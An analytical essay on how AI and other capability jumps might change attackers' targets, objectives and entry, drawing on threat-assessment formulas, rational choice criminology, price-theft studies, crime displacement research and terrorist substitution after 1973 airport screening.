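# How new capabilities change what malicious actors attempt

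## What an attacker chooses, and what a new capability could change

Criminals, terrorists and hostile states adopt new technology much as everyone else does, and it can change their behaviour in two ways. It can make an attack they already carry out faster or cheaper. It can also change whom they attack or what they want, and draw in people who had never attacked anyone. For example, two gangs might both live off phishing, the practice of sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. One gang becomes more productive by using an AI model to send ten times as many of the same emails. The other chooses new victims, using the model to search stolen mailboxes for embarrassing secrets and then blackmailing people it would never have targeted before.

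Email providers and banks already filter phishing messages, and to defend against the first gang they mostly need more of that filtering. The second gang's victims may have no protection at all, because until now nobody had a reason to attack them.

The question comes up with any capability jump, meaning a large and fairly sudden fall in the cost, skill or time that some kind of attack requires. Cheap hobby drones caused one such jump. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early and wide-ranging study of how AI might help attackers, noted that these drones had only recently allowed non-state groups such as the Islamic State to attack from the air.

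A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Uplift is how much a particular tool, such as an AI model, improves an attacker's ability. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data, usually by encrypting it, so that the attacker can demand payment to release it.

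Open-weight models spread capabilities beyond the control of the companies that first developed them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put these models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026), a summary of the assessment's 2026 edition.

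### Five effects and a test

A capability jump could have any of five effects, and several may occur together.

The simplest effect of a new capability is greater efficiency. Attackers mount the same attack on the same sort of target, but more often, with less labour or with a higher success rate. Official warnings about AI mostly describe this effect. The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity*, a notice to organisations in Northern Ireland, warns that AI is making it easier and faster to find and exploit weaknesses. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a May 2025 forecast by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), predicts that AI will lead to more intrusions, and more damaging ones, by improving existing techniques rather than by creating new kinds of attack.

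A new method is a way of attacking that the attacker could not use before. The 2018 study gave the example of imitating a particular person's voice. Few people can do this convincingly, but speech synthesis was starting to make it easy at the time.

A new target is a person or organisation that was previously not worth the effort of attacking. The same researchers gave the example of spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors the message to one recipient. The attacker has to pick a valuable victim, study that person's contacts and write something plausible, and this effort limits how many people they target. If software does part of this work, attackers can also target less valuable victims.

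A new objective is a change in what the attacker wants. A gang that turns from theft to selling state secrets still wants money, so it has changed only its target and method. A militant group that used to seek publicity and now seeks mass deaths has changed its objective. A new objective is the most alarming of the five effects and the hardest to establish, because we can only infer objectives from what people do and say. Among the ways AI would expand existing threats, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* listed more attackers, a higher rate of attack and more targets, but no new objectives. The closest it came was to suggest that AI might make people more willing to attack by hiding their identity and distancing them from their victims. As evidence for the effect of distance, it noted that military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets, often develop post-traumatic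 stress. This shows that remote killing still hurts the people who do it, but it doesn't show whether more remote killing would attract anyone new.

Entry, the last effect, means that people who would not otherwise have attacked begin to do so. It is easy to confuse with existing attackers becoming more capable. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya reports findings by the AI company Anthropic that are consistent with AI letting low-skilled attackers work at the technical level of far more capable ones. If so, apparent sophistication has become a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is. But these people were already attackers before they used AI, so their improvement does not count as entry.

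Greater efficiency raises the number of attacks or their success rate, while a change of choice alters the mix of targets, objectives or attackers. Suppose gangs make 900 attempts in a year to extort companies and 100 to extort private individuals. If they make 1,800 and 200 the year after a new tool appears, the total has doubled but the mix has stayed the same, which is what efficiency alone would produce. If the figures are instead 900 and 1,100, something has changed the gangs' choice of target.

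By this test, a new method alone does not count as a change of choice. A gang that switches from written lures to cloned voices, but still steals the same money from the same people, has changed only its method. New methods are on the list because they can put new targets or objectives within reach.

The test works better on attempts than on successes, because a tool that beats household defences but fails against corporate ones would shift the mix of successful attacks even if nobody had picked a new target. The mix of targets can also shift without a new tool. When companies improve their security, gangs may move on to individuals, a response criminologists call displacement. Newcomers who copy established gangs don't change that mix, so their entry shows up only if someone can count the attackers.

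### Threat as capability times intent

Security agencies usually judge a threat by combining what an adversary wants to do with what it is able to do. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the written formula to a 1958 paper on disarmament by J. David Singer:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because capability and intent are multiplied, the threat disappears if either is zero. Singer wanted to reduce capability by handing weapons over to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended instead through a change in intent, when the Soviet Union fell. The pairing is older than Singer's paper. In *Rethinking Threat*, a doctoral thesis on intelligence analysis, Vandepeer (2011) found it in British and American intelligence documents from the late 1940s. He also found that agencies were still applying it, with little modification,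 to terrorist groups half a century later. Nicolò Miotto, writing for the European Leadership Network, names the same two factors as the main ones for judging whether terrorists will use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He uses "intent" to mean the purpose that drives the group, and "capability" to mean its ability to plan, organise and carry out an attack.

If an analyst estimates how a new tool changes the threat by raising the figure for capability and leaving the figure for intent alone, they are assuming that the two are independent. Multiplying the two figures does not require this assumption, and people seldom state it.

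An earlier NCSC assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, includes a table that sorts attackers into three classes, from highly capable states down to novice criminals and hacktivists. For each class, the table estimates how much AI would improve reconnaissance, deception, malicious software and other stages of an attack, on a scale from minimal to significant uplift. It lists a single, fixed intent for each class, "high" for the first two and "opportunistic" for the third. Treating intent as fixed over two years is reasonable for states, whose aims are unlikely to shift just because their hackers have better software. It is much less reasonable for novices, because an opportunist's intent depends on the opportunities available, and a new tool changes those.

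A little arithmetic shows what goes missing. If both factors can move, then

change in threat = old intent × change in capability + new capability × change in intent

An analyst who holds intent fixed can underestimate or overestimate the threat from a new capability, because the capability may also change intent. Suppose threat is capability multiplied by intent, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a tool raises a group's capability from 0.2 to 0.4 (invented figures). If intent stays at 0.5, the threat doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. If the prospect of success raises intent to 0.75, the threat triples to 0.3. If the tool makes some other crime more attractive and intent to carry out this attack drops to 0.25, the threat stays at 0.1.

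The factors can also be related without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 100,000 people, of whom 100 want to commit some attack and 1,000 have the skill for it. If skill and desire are unrelated, about one person will have both, and a tool that gives everybody the skill raises that number to 100. But people who badly want to do something often learn how. If 80 of the 100 have already done so, the tool adds only 20, and an estimate that assumes independence overstates its effect about fivefold.

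Risk analysts have met this problem in a related formula, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence to set priorities for protecting American infrastructure from terrorists. An abstract reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch (2009) lists the formula's failure to adjust for correlations among these components as one of its basic limitations.

Vandepeer's broader complaint is that two factors are too few to describe non-state attackers. During the Cold War the adversary was a known state and its intentions seemed plain, so analysts could concentrate on counting its weapons. With terrorist groups, they may not know who the adversary is, let alone what it wants. Others have responded by adding factors. *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009), a handbook chapter, treats threat as the product of capability, intent and the authority to engage a particular target. A third factor may improve the description,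 but the independence problem remains as long as analysts estimate each factor separately.

### How offenders decide

To predict how intent would respond to capability, we need some account of how attackers make decisions. The most influential one in criminology is the rational choice perspective, which holds that offenders weigh the effort, risk and reward of a crime. Cornish and Clarke (2017), in *The Reasoning Criminal*, a collection first published in 1986, start from the assumption that offenders seek to benefit themselves. This involves decisions, however rudimentary, that show some rationality within limits of time, ability and information. The benefit need not be money. Smith, in *Rational choice*, points out that an offender's purposes can be emotional as well as instrumental, and that not every offender has the intelligence, nerve or skill for every crime. An AI model can plausibly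 supply some of the skill, but less clearly the nerve.

Cornish and Clarke insist on studying specific crimes. They treat even "residential burglary" as too broad, since burglars in middle-class suburbs, public housing and wealthy enclaves differ in motive and method. On that view, one has to ask which crimes AI makes more attractive, and to whom, because it makes little sense to ask this about crime in general.

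Cornish and Clarke also separate the decision to become involved in a kind of crime from the decision to commit a particular one. People become involved over a long time, influenced by their background, values and needs, but a burglar usually chooses a particular house quickly, based on opportunity, effort and immediate risk. A new tool can change those three things straight away, so if Cornish and Clarke are right, existing offenders should change their targets and methods before new people take up the crime. This is an inference from their model, which they built around burglars, and it could be wrong where a tool removes the one obstacle that had kept willing people out.

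The studies in Cornish and Clarke's collection support a loose version of the theory. Some robbers chose between crimes based on risk, avoiding burglary because they feared meeting the householder. But many robberies were impulsive, and Cornish and Clarke concede that the economist's model of expected utility, in which a person weights each outcome by its probability, does not capture how offenders think. They also warn that interviews can make crimes seem more rational than they were.

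Critics of the rational choice model object that many offenders act from anger, ideology or habit. Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, accepted that the model explains theft and similar crimes well enough. He argued that it does not explain "expressive" crimes well, such as drunken assault, hoax emergency calls and gang violence, where emotion is much of the motive. He cited Exum's experiment on alcohol, anger and violent decisions, which led Exum to suggest that the model may explain only cool-headed behaviour.

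Farrell (2010), in a reply also titled *Situational crime prevention and its discontents*, argued that expressive crimes fit readily into the choice framework. Tilley (2014), reviewing a reprint of *The Reasoning Criminal*, thought much of the criticism was aimed at a caricature, since the original contributors never described offenders as cold calculators. But Tilley also held that moral and emotional reasons are more than errors in a calculation. Someone may kill a man out of hatred, believe the man deserves it as a traitor, and still take care not to get caught.

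That example suggests that anger or conviction may settle what a person wants, while effort and risk still shape how the person pursues it. The objection is therefore strongest when applied to whether a new capability changes objectives, and weaker when applied to targets and methods. Research on political violence supports the point about objectives. Ginges and Atran argue that calculation of costs and benefits is an inadequate framework for such acts, because people defending sacred values may follow principle even when their prospects are poor. Atran (2025) describes "devoted actors" whose identity has fused with that of their group. A cheaper weapon might well change the targets and methods such people choose, but it would not be the source of their cause.

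Habit may delay changes in what attackers attempt. The Centre for Analytic Criminology's *Situational Action Theory* outlines a theory developed by the criminologist Per-Olof Wikström, which holds that people in familiar circumstances often react to cues without considering alternatives, and deliberate mainly when circumstances are unfamiliar. A habitual fraudster might therefore use a new tool to commit the same fraud more efficiently, and consider what else it could do only after something disrupted the routine.

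Wikström's theory also implies that a new capability would turn only some people into attackers. A person has to see a crime as an option before weighing whether to commit it, and many people's moral rules keep it from even occurring to them. Making the crime easier will not tempt them. New attackers would have to come from among those who already see the crime as an option but have so far lacked the means, the nerve or a good enough reason.

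## How a fall in cost changes which target is worth attacking

People who already see crime as an option still have to pick a crime and a victim. A simple rule describes how a calculating attacker would do it. Each possible attack has a value:

value = chance of success × gain − cost − expected penalty

The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the harm the punishment would do. The attacker takes the option with the highest value, provided it is above zero, the value of doing nothing.

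The rule is a version of a model the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. *The Changing Returns to Crime* (Draca, Koutmeridis and Machin, 2019) uses a slightly more detailed form, in which the alternative to crime is a legal wage. There, a potential thief considers whether stealing pays better than working and which goods are most profitable to steal.

### One large firm or a hundred small ones

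Suppose a gang has enough people to run one extortion campaign at a time. It can attack one large firm, which costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of bringing in $1 million. Or it can attack a hundred small firms, which costs $3,000 per firm and has a 10% chance of bringing in $20,000 from each. These figures are invented, and the example ignores penalties for now.

Large firm: 10% × $1,000,000 − $40,000 = $60,000

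Small firms: 100 × (10% × $20,000 − $3,000) = −$100,000

The gang attacks the large firm. Then a new tool cuts the cost of both campaigns by the same percentage.

| Cut in all costs | Value of one large firm | Value of a hundred small firms | Gang's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | −$100,000 | Large firm |
| 50% | $80,000 | $50,000 | Large firm |
| 60% | $84,000 | $80,000 | Large firm |
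| 65% | $86,000 | $95,000 | Small firms |
| 90% | $96,000 | $170,000 | Small firms |

The tool changes the target even though it gives the same proportional saving on both. The small-firm campaign costs $300,000 in total, so each percentage point off the cost saves the gang $3,000. On the large firm it saves only $400. If c is the fraction of the old cost that remains, the two campaigns are worth the same when

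100,000 − 40,000c = 200,000 − 300,000c

This gives c ≈ 0.38, so the gang switches when costs have fallen by about 62%.

Until then, falling costs only increase the gang's profit from the same kind of victim. After a 60% fall, an observer would have seen no attacks on small firms and might reasonably conclude that they were safe, but a further fall of five percentage points would bring a hundred attacks on them. Small firms had been profitable targets since costs fell by a third, but the gang made more by attacking the large firm. A gang with more staff would have attacked both from that point.

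Cheaper attacks do not always push attackers towards smaller victims. As costs approach zero, the choice depends only on the expected gains, which are $200,000 for the small firms together and $100,000 for the large one. If each small firm paid $9,000 instead of $20,000, their total would be $90,000, and no fall in costs could make them the better choice.

A penalty can also prevent the switch, because a tool that makes attacks cheaper may not reduce the risk of arrest. Suppose each firm attacked adds $1,000 of expected penalty. With costs down 90%, the large firm is worth $95,000 and the small firms $70,000, so the gang stays with the large firm.

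The rule doesn't account for how much the gang dislikes risk. When the two campaigns have equal value, the attack on the large firm loses money nine times out of ten. The small-firm campaign costs about $115,000, which six payments would cover. If the outcomes are independent, the gang would get at least six about 94% of the time. A cautious gang might therefore switch to small firms well before costs had fallen by 62%.

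### Which cost has fallen

Real tools seldom reduce all costs by the same percentage. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits of a particular kind of crime. Burglary, for example, may require a way into the house, the nerve to risk meeting the owner and a buyer for the goods. Online fraud requires none of these, but the fraudster needs people who will believe the story and a way to collect their money. Two crimes with the same expected profit can therefore attract different people, and a new tool may change only one of a crime's properties.

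Clarke later listed the properties that make goods attractive to thieves: they are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable. In their Home Office study *An evaluation of government/law enforcement interventions aimed at reducing metal theft*, Morgan, Hoare and Byron (2015) quote his view that disposability largely determines how much people steal. Thieves who live off stealing need to sell what they take.

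Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that turning access into money is much harder for online criminals than it looks. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen passwords needs "money mules", people who receive the money and send it on in a form that the bank can't recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice before transactions start to fail, so a thief who is short of mules gains little from stealing passwords more cheaply. Ransomware gangs later switched to different victims as they found new ways to get paid.

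The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose that $1,000 of the $3,000 spent on each small firm pays for breaking in, and $2,000 for pressing the firm to pay and collecting the money. If a tool made break-ins free, the gang would still spend $2,000 on each small firm for an expected gain of $2,000. The campaign would only break even, so the gang would have no reason to switch from the large firm to the small ones.

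### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why most of the roughly two billion people then using the internet came to no harm. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts. About a fifth of users chose a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year, according to estimates.

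Their explanation is that an attack has to pay on average, over everyone the attacker tries. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Florêncio and Herley write the attacker's expected profit roughly as follows:

profit = chance that the bank does not stop the fraud × total expected takings from everyone attacked − cost of reaching them all

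An attacker's expected takings from one person are the chance that the person falls for the attack multiplied by what the attacker would gain. Attackers choose the most profitable kind of attack. They usually don't know who has money or who is careless until they attack.

A careless person with a full bank account can be safe because there are too few similar people to make an attack worthwhile, or because such people are too hard to find. Other people's caution also helps, since it lowers the average return and can make the whole attack unprofitable. But if the cost of attacking falls far enough, careless people can lose this protection without changing their behavior.

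Herley calls cost the "principal brake on attacker effort" and distinguishes attacks by how their cost grows. Reaching twice as many people costs only a little more in a scalable attack, such as mass phishing, while the cost of a non-scalable attack, such as spear phishing, rises in proportion to the number of victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that a non-scalable attacker must be able to see which victims are worth more than average.

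Herley works out how hard it is to find profitable victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed to cover costs. The attacker then needs a visible sign, such as an address or occupation, that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everybody else. For comparison, Herley cites figures by which a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common among women with breast cancer than among those without it. An attacker who uses a stricter sign will miss most of the profitable victims.

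A fall in cost makes this problem easier. If each attempt becomes 90% cheaper, as might happen when an AI model does the research and writing, the attacker can break even with one success in 200. The sign then needs to be only 50 times more common among profitable victims. That is still demanding, but an attacker could now profit from a much less reliable sign.

The argument so far is based on costs. The low rate of harm fits it, but would also fit if there were very few attackers or if banks caught nearly all fraud. To see whether offenders respond to changes in profit, we need cases in which the profit changed and somebody counted the crimes.

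### Whether thieves follow payoffs

A criminal's costs are hard to observe, so most of the evidence concerns the gain. Metal theft is useful to study because world markets largely set the price of metal. British thieves can't influence that price, and scrap dealers pay close to the published one.

Sidebottom, Ashby and Johnson (2014), in *Copper Cable Theft*, compared the price of copper with police records of thefts of cable in use on the British railway network over 76 months between 2006 and 2012. Thefts tended to rise and fall with the price. The researchers still found support for this link after testing whether unemployment or changes in railway theft in general explained the pattern instead. They could not explain a downward trend in the later years.

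Draca and colleagues covered far more goods. They matched London police records of items stolen each month from 2002 to 2012 with shop prices for 44 kinds of goods, from clothes to power tools. After allowing for seasonal patterns and for changes that affected all goods, they found that a 10% rise in the price of an item went with 3.5% more thefts of it, on average. Most of the response came within three months.

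This result could mislead in two obvious ways. Victims may be more likely to report a theft when the item is expensive, which would make thefts seem to rise with prices. Draca and colleagues checked this against a national survey that includes crimes not reported to the police, and found a similar or slightly stronger response. A fashionable item may also become more common as it becomes more expensive, giving thieves more of it to steal. To address this, the researchers looked at metals and used only the changes in British scrap prices that followed from world prices. The response was much larger, with about 15% more thefts for a 10% rise in metal prices, and 18% more for copper.

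These results show that thieves take more of what has become valuable, but not what the same thieves would otherwise have done. Draca and colleagues leave open whether higher prices draw offenders away from other crimes. Kirchmaier, Machin and colleagues (2020), in *Prices, Policing and Policy*, looked at railway police records from 2007 to 2015 and found that other kinds of theft hardly changed with metal prices. If metal thieves had switched from other kinds of theft, those thefts should have fallen when metal prices rose. But metal theft is a small share of all crime, so the fall could be too small to see. Kirchmaier and colleagues also point out that metal theft rose and fell sharply while the pool of potential offenders stayed fairly stable. This suggests that the opportunities changed more than the people did, though some of those people may never have stolen anything before.

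The best evidence on how criminals choose victims comes from burglary. *Expected Returns to Crime and Crime Location* (Braakmann, Chevalier and Wilson, 2024) uses the widespread belief in Britain that South Asian families keep gold jewellery at home. If burglars follow payoffs, a rise in the gold price should make these families' homes more attractive than others nearby. An earlier version of the study compared neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people within the same local authority, month by month, from 2011 to 2019. When the gold price rose by 1%, burglaries in neighbourhoods with an unusually large South Asian population rose by 0.056% more than elsewhere. Burglary there was about twice as sensitive to the gold price as in other neighbourhoods.

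The same pattern did not appear in poor neighbourhoods or in those with many residents from other ethnic minorities, which makes a general economic cause less likely. The mix of targets changed even though the burglars had no new tool. But the effect is small. A 10% rise in the gold price would add about half a percent to burglaries in the affected neighbourhoods, relative to the others. Burglaries in surrounding areas also rose with the gold price, so the study does not show that burglars abandoned one set of homes for another.

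All these studies deal with higher gains, whereas a new tool usually lowers costs. The rule treats an extra dollar of expected gain and a dollar saved as equivalent, but offenders may not. Metal theft after 2011 gives some evidence of how offenders respond to a change in costs. During 2012, scrap dealers across England and Wales began asking people who sold metal for cash to show identification, under a police scheme called Operation Tornado. In December the government barred dealers from paying cash at all. These measures made stolen metal harder and riskier to sell.

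The average number of thefts from electricity and telecommunications networks fell from about 47 to 24 per region per month, and Morgan and colleagues found that lower metal prices could explain only part of the fall. Kirchmaier and colleagues compared areas that joined the scheme early with those that joined late, and found that the scheme reduced metal theft. Police stepped up enforcement at the same time, so the result does not isolate the effect of cost, but it supports Clarke's view that thieves care a great deal about how easily they can sell what they steal.

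None of these studies found a jump like the one in the worked example. Draca and colleagues checked whether the steep rise in copper prices between 2005 and 2007 had set off a rush that distorted their estimates, and found no sign that it had. One reason may be that crime figures combine many offenders, who switch at different points. Florêncio and Herley note that attackers have different costs, so the best attack for one may not be the best for another. Crowding may also slow the change. In Draca and colleagues' model, the risk of getting caught rises as more thieves go after the same goods, until those goods are no more attractive than the alternatives. A sudden change across many attackers is more likely if they have similar costs, for instance because they use the same tool.

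### Where the rule fails

Attackers act on what they believe about costs and gains, and they may be wrong. A profitable kind of attack may go unused for a long time because nobody has realised that a new tool makes it possible. Herley explains that attackers need to have found many profitable victims before they can learn to recognise them, which could prolong the delay. Mistaken beliefs can also lead to more attacks. Herley notes that press reports often describe cybercrime as an easy way to make billions, while detailed studies find much smaller earnings. Anyone who believed the reports might attempt attacks that lose money.

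The speed of the response in London is weak evidence that habit matters little, because a burglar who is already in a house and takes the jewellery instead of the stereo has hardly changed routine. A gang that moves from one large firm to a hundred small ones has to find its victims in a new way and deal with many more of them at once. The price studies provide little evidence about how quickly offenders make changes of that size.

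The rule is weakest when the attacker wants something other than money. Florêncio and Herley leave out attacks motivated by revenge, curiosity or a desire for fame, and Draca and colleagues note that earlier research found weaker effects of economic incentives on violent crime. Somebody who wants revenge on a former employer has only one target, even if the cost of attacking others falls. One could count the satisfaction of revenge as a gain, but without an independent way to measure it, almost any choice can be made to fit the rule afterwards.

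## What attackers do when one option is blocked

The price studies don't show what thieves would otherwise have done. Research on crime prevention comes closer. Critics of measures such as better locks or extra police on a troubled street object that offenders will simply go elsewhere, and criminologists have spent decades checking whether this displacement happens.

CREST, a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes six kinds of displacement. Offenders may move to another place, wait for another time, pick another target, use another method or turn to another offence. In the sixth kind, new offenders replace the old ones. For example, if police arrest a drug dealer but the customers remain, somebody else may take over the trade.

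Only some of these shifts alter the mix of targets, objectives or attackers. A change of target alters it directly, and a change of offender counts as entry if the newcomers had never offended before. A change of time or method doesn't alter the mix. A change of place usually doesn't either, since a burglar who moves two streets away is still breaking into the same sort of house. A change of offence often brings new victims, but a burglar who takes up street robbery still wants money. None of the six kinds of shift is in itself a change of objective, so displacement research is of little help in understanding how objectives change.

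Crime can also decrease in places or among targets that a preventive measure did not cover. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. Offenders seldom know exactly where a measure applies, so they may overestimate how far the extra risk of arrest extends. They may also decide that the remaining opportunities are not worth the effort.

### How often crime moves

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) gives the fullest count of displacement and diffusion of benefits. It reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than reform the people who commit them. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covers 572 separate tests. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The breakdown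 below comes from *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for American police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

| What might change | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion are nearly tied in the bottom row only because it includes the tests of place. Without them, displacement appeared in 84 of the remaining 300 tests, or 28%, and diffusion in 52, or 17%. The evidence that protection spills over to others therefore comes mainly from studies of crime in neighbouring streets. When researchers looked for changes of target or offence, they found displacement more often than diffusion, although about two-thirds or more of those tests showed no displacement.

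These percentages are only a rough guide to how offenders behave. Evaluators may check whether offenders switched targets mainly where they already suspect it, which would inflate the 33%. The tally also counts a slight rise in nearby crime the same as a large one.

Guerette and Bowers had enough data for 13 of the evaluations to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. They measured the change in crime around each project relative to the change inside it, after allowing for the general trend. If a scheme prevented 100 burglaries but 30 extra ones occurred nearby, the net reduction would be 70. On average, the displaced crime was smaller than the reduction, so the projects still reduced crime overall. Earlier reviews had also suggested that displacement was limited. In 1993, Eck found substantial displacement in only three of 33 studies.

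Later meta-analyses, which pool the sizes of effects instead of counting studies' conclusions, found much the same. In 2011 Bowers, Johnson and colleagues published one on policing concentrated in small areas, such as extra patrols and crackdowns. For each of 16 evaluations with usable figures, they compared the change in crime around the policed area with the change in a similar area elsewhere. They found that diffusion of benefits was at least as likely as displacement. Johnson and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2012 for situational projects. Braga and colleagues, also in 2012, found a small but statistically significant fall in crime around policed hot spots, based on 13 studies. These reviews share some evaluations, so they are not independent confirmation of one another, and nearly all their evidence concerns crime close to the protected area.

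CREST's own review of studies published up to March 2021 found much higher rates. Of the 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and 30 of the 33 that looked for diffusion found it. The difference may come partly from counting whole studies instead of single tests, because a study that tests for four kinds of displacement and finds one counts as positive. CREST also warns that many of the studies had weak designs, which makes it hard to tell whether the preventive measure caused the change.

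### Who switches and who gives up

Some offenders do not look for a replacement. Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 book, and 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether crime moves depends on how motivated the offenders are, what else they know how to do, and what other opportunities are within reach. People who live off crime or need money for drugs are more likely to switch than casual offenders. Someone who occasionally pockets an item at the local supermarket is unlikely to travel across town to steal when the store improves its security. After police closed streets and increased patrols in a London prostitution area, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many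 weren't very committed to the trade and had seen it as an easy way to make money, so they quit when it became harder.

Those who do switch tend to choose similar crimes and familiar places. A new kind of crime may require skills they lack, and an unfamiliar neighbourhood makes it harder to judge the risks or plan an escape. In illegal markets, competitors may also keep newcomers out by force. After banks in New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies at the machines fell, and researchers found no rise in bank robberies or other kinds of robbery.

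Even a small switch can take time. In 2004, Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield evaluated a scheme that restricted access to the backs of houses. Burglars began to get in through the front more often, but not immediately. Burglary as a whole still fell substantially, so the offenders who adapted did not make up for those who stopped.

### Why changes of offence are hard to see

Changes of offence account for nearly a quarter of the tests in Guerette and Bowers's review, second only to changes of place. But they are hard to detect. A burglar who moves to another street still shows up in the burglary figures, while burglars who switch crimes could spread across a dozen others, and a small rise in each would be easy to miss. Some of these crimes, such as shoplifting and internet fraud, seldom reach police records. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that published studies may understate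 displacement for this reason.

The net effect of displacement is also hard to measure. If a scheme prevents 100 burglaries and leads to 100 more cases of pickpocketing, the number of crimes has not changed, but most people would call this an improvement. The criminologists Barr and Pease called shifts to less serious crime benign displacement and shifts to more serious crime malign displacement. Economists can put a price on the harm from each crime, including the victim's distress, but the estimated net effect then depends on those prices.

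CREST found only two studies in which offenders appeared to have switched to a different type of crime. In one, vehicle theft, bicycle theft, robbery and theft from the person all increased after households installed devices to prevent burglary. CREST found only one clear change of target, in which household burglary fell and commercial burglary rose after a scheme to mark property in people's homes.

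In the review's only example of a change of offender, port employees in Rotterdam became involved in cocaine trafficking after the port introduced new security measures. They got around security checks for the smugglers, or supplied them with information and access cards. Employees presumably became more useful to the smugglers because outsiders could no longer get in as easily. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it means that blocking some attackers can draw in others.

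### Airport screening in 1973

Terrorists are a harder test of the idea that blocked offenders often give up, because they are usually more committed than shoplifters. Economists who study terrorism use the term "substitution" for attackers switching from one kind of attack to another when the first becomes relatively harder, riskier or more expensive. The best-studied example is airport screening in the United States.

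Hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 American airliners between 1968 and 1972. By 5 January 1973, the US government required airlines to search every passenger and all hand luggage electronically for weapons. Only one hijacking took place that year, and ten more took place over the next three years.

In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), Landes asked how much of the fall in hijackings was due to deterrence. He estimated how the number of hijackings in each quarter varied with the chance of arrest, the chance of prison after an arrest and the length of sentences. About half the quarters had no hijackings, so he also analysed the number of days, and of flights, between hijackings. Hijackings were less frequent when arrest and prison were more likely and when sentences were longer.

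The pattern of hijackings up to 1972 suggests that, without screening and with the chance of arrest still at its 1972 level, there would have been at least 41 more hijackings by the autumn of 1976, and perhaps 60 or more, on top of the 11 that occurred.

Landes tested some people's view that hijacking had been a fad that was bound to pass, using hijackings in other countries to gauge the fad's strength. He estimated that halving the fad between 1968 and 1972 would have reduced American hijackings by 15% to 19%, while raising the average chance of arrest from 45% to 80% would have reduced them by 55% to 63%.

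Landes counted only hijackings. If a would-be hijacker had kidnapped a diplomat instead, his figures would have recorded a success for deterrence.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined whether terrorists switch to other kinds of attack when a policy blocks one. They used quarterly figures from 1968 to 1988 for several kinds of transnational terrorist attack, meaning attacks that involve more than one country. Their statistical model predicts the number of attacks of each kind in a quarter from the recent numbers of every kind, and they used it to test whether those numbers shifted when a new policy began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose.

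Sandler's later paper, *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (2003), reports that each quarter there were 14 fewer hijackings, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve aircraft, and 7 more assassinations. Together, the increases exceed the drop in hijackings, but the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, an article about Enders's work, describes the switch as one-for-one.

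The United States had a similar experience after it began fortifying its embassies in October 1976. According to Sandler, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but more diplomats and military staff were assassinated after they left the protected buildings. He considers those killings more costly to society than the attacks the fortifications prevented, which would make this a case of malign displacement.

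Enders and Sandler also found that some types of attack rose or fell together. Metal detectors reduced both hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, although they did not protect diplomats outside airports. This looks more like a diffusion of benefits than displacement. Even in the study that best supports substitution, blocking one type of attack did not increase all the others.

A 2006 systematic review of counterterrorism research by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, screening led to about 6 fewer hijackings and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per time period, with no statistically significant change in the total. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they were mostly different analyses of the same events. Public Safety Canada's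 summary of the review reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism measures. It also concludes that fortifying embassies does not appear to reduce attacks on them, which conflicts with Sandler's account.

### Terrorists and other hijackers

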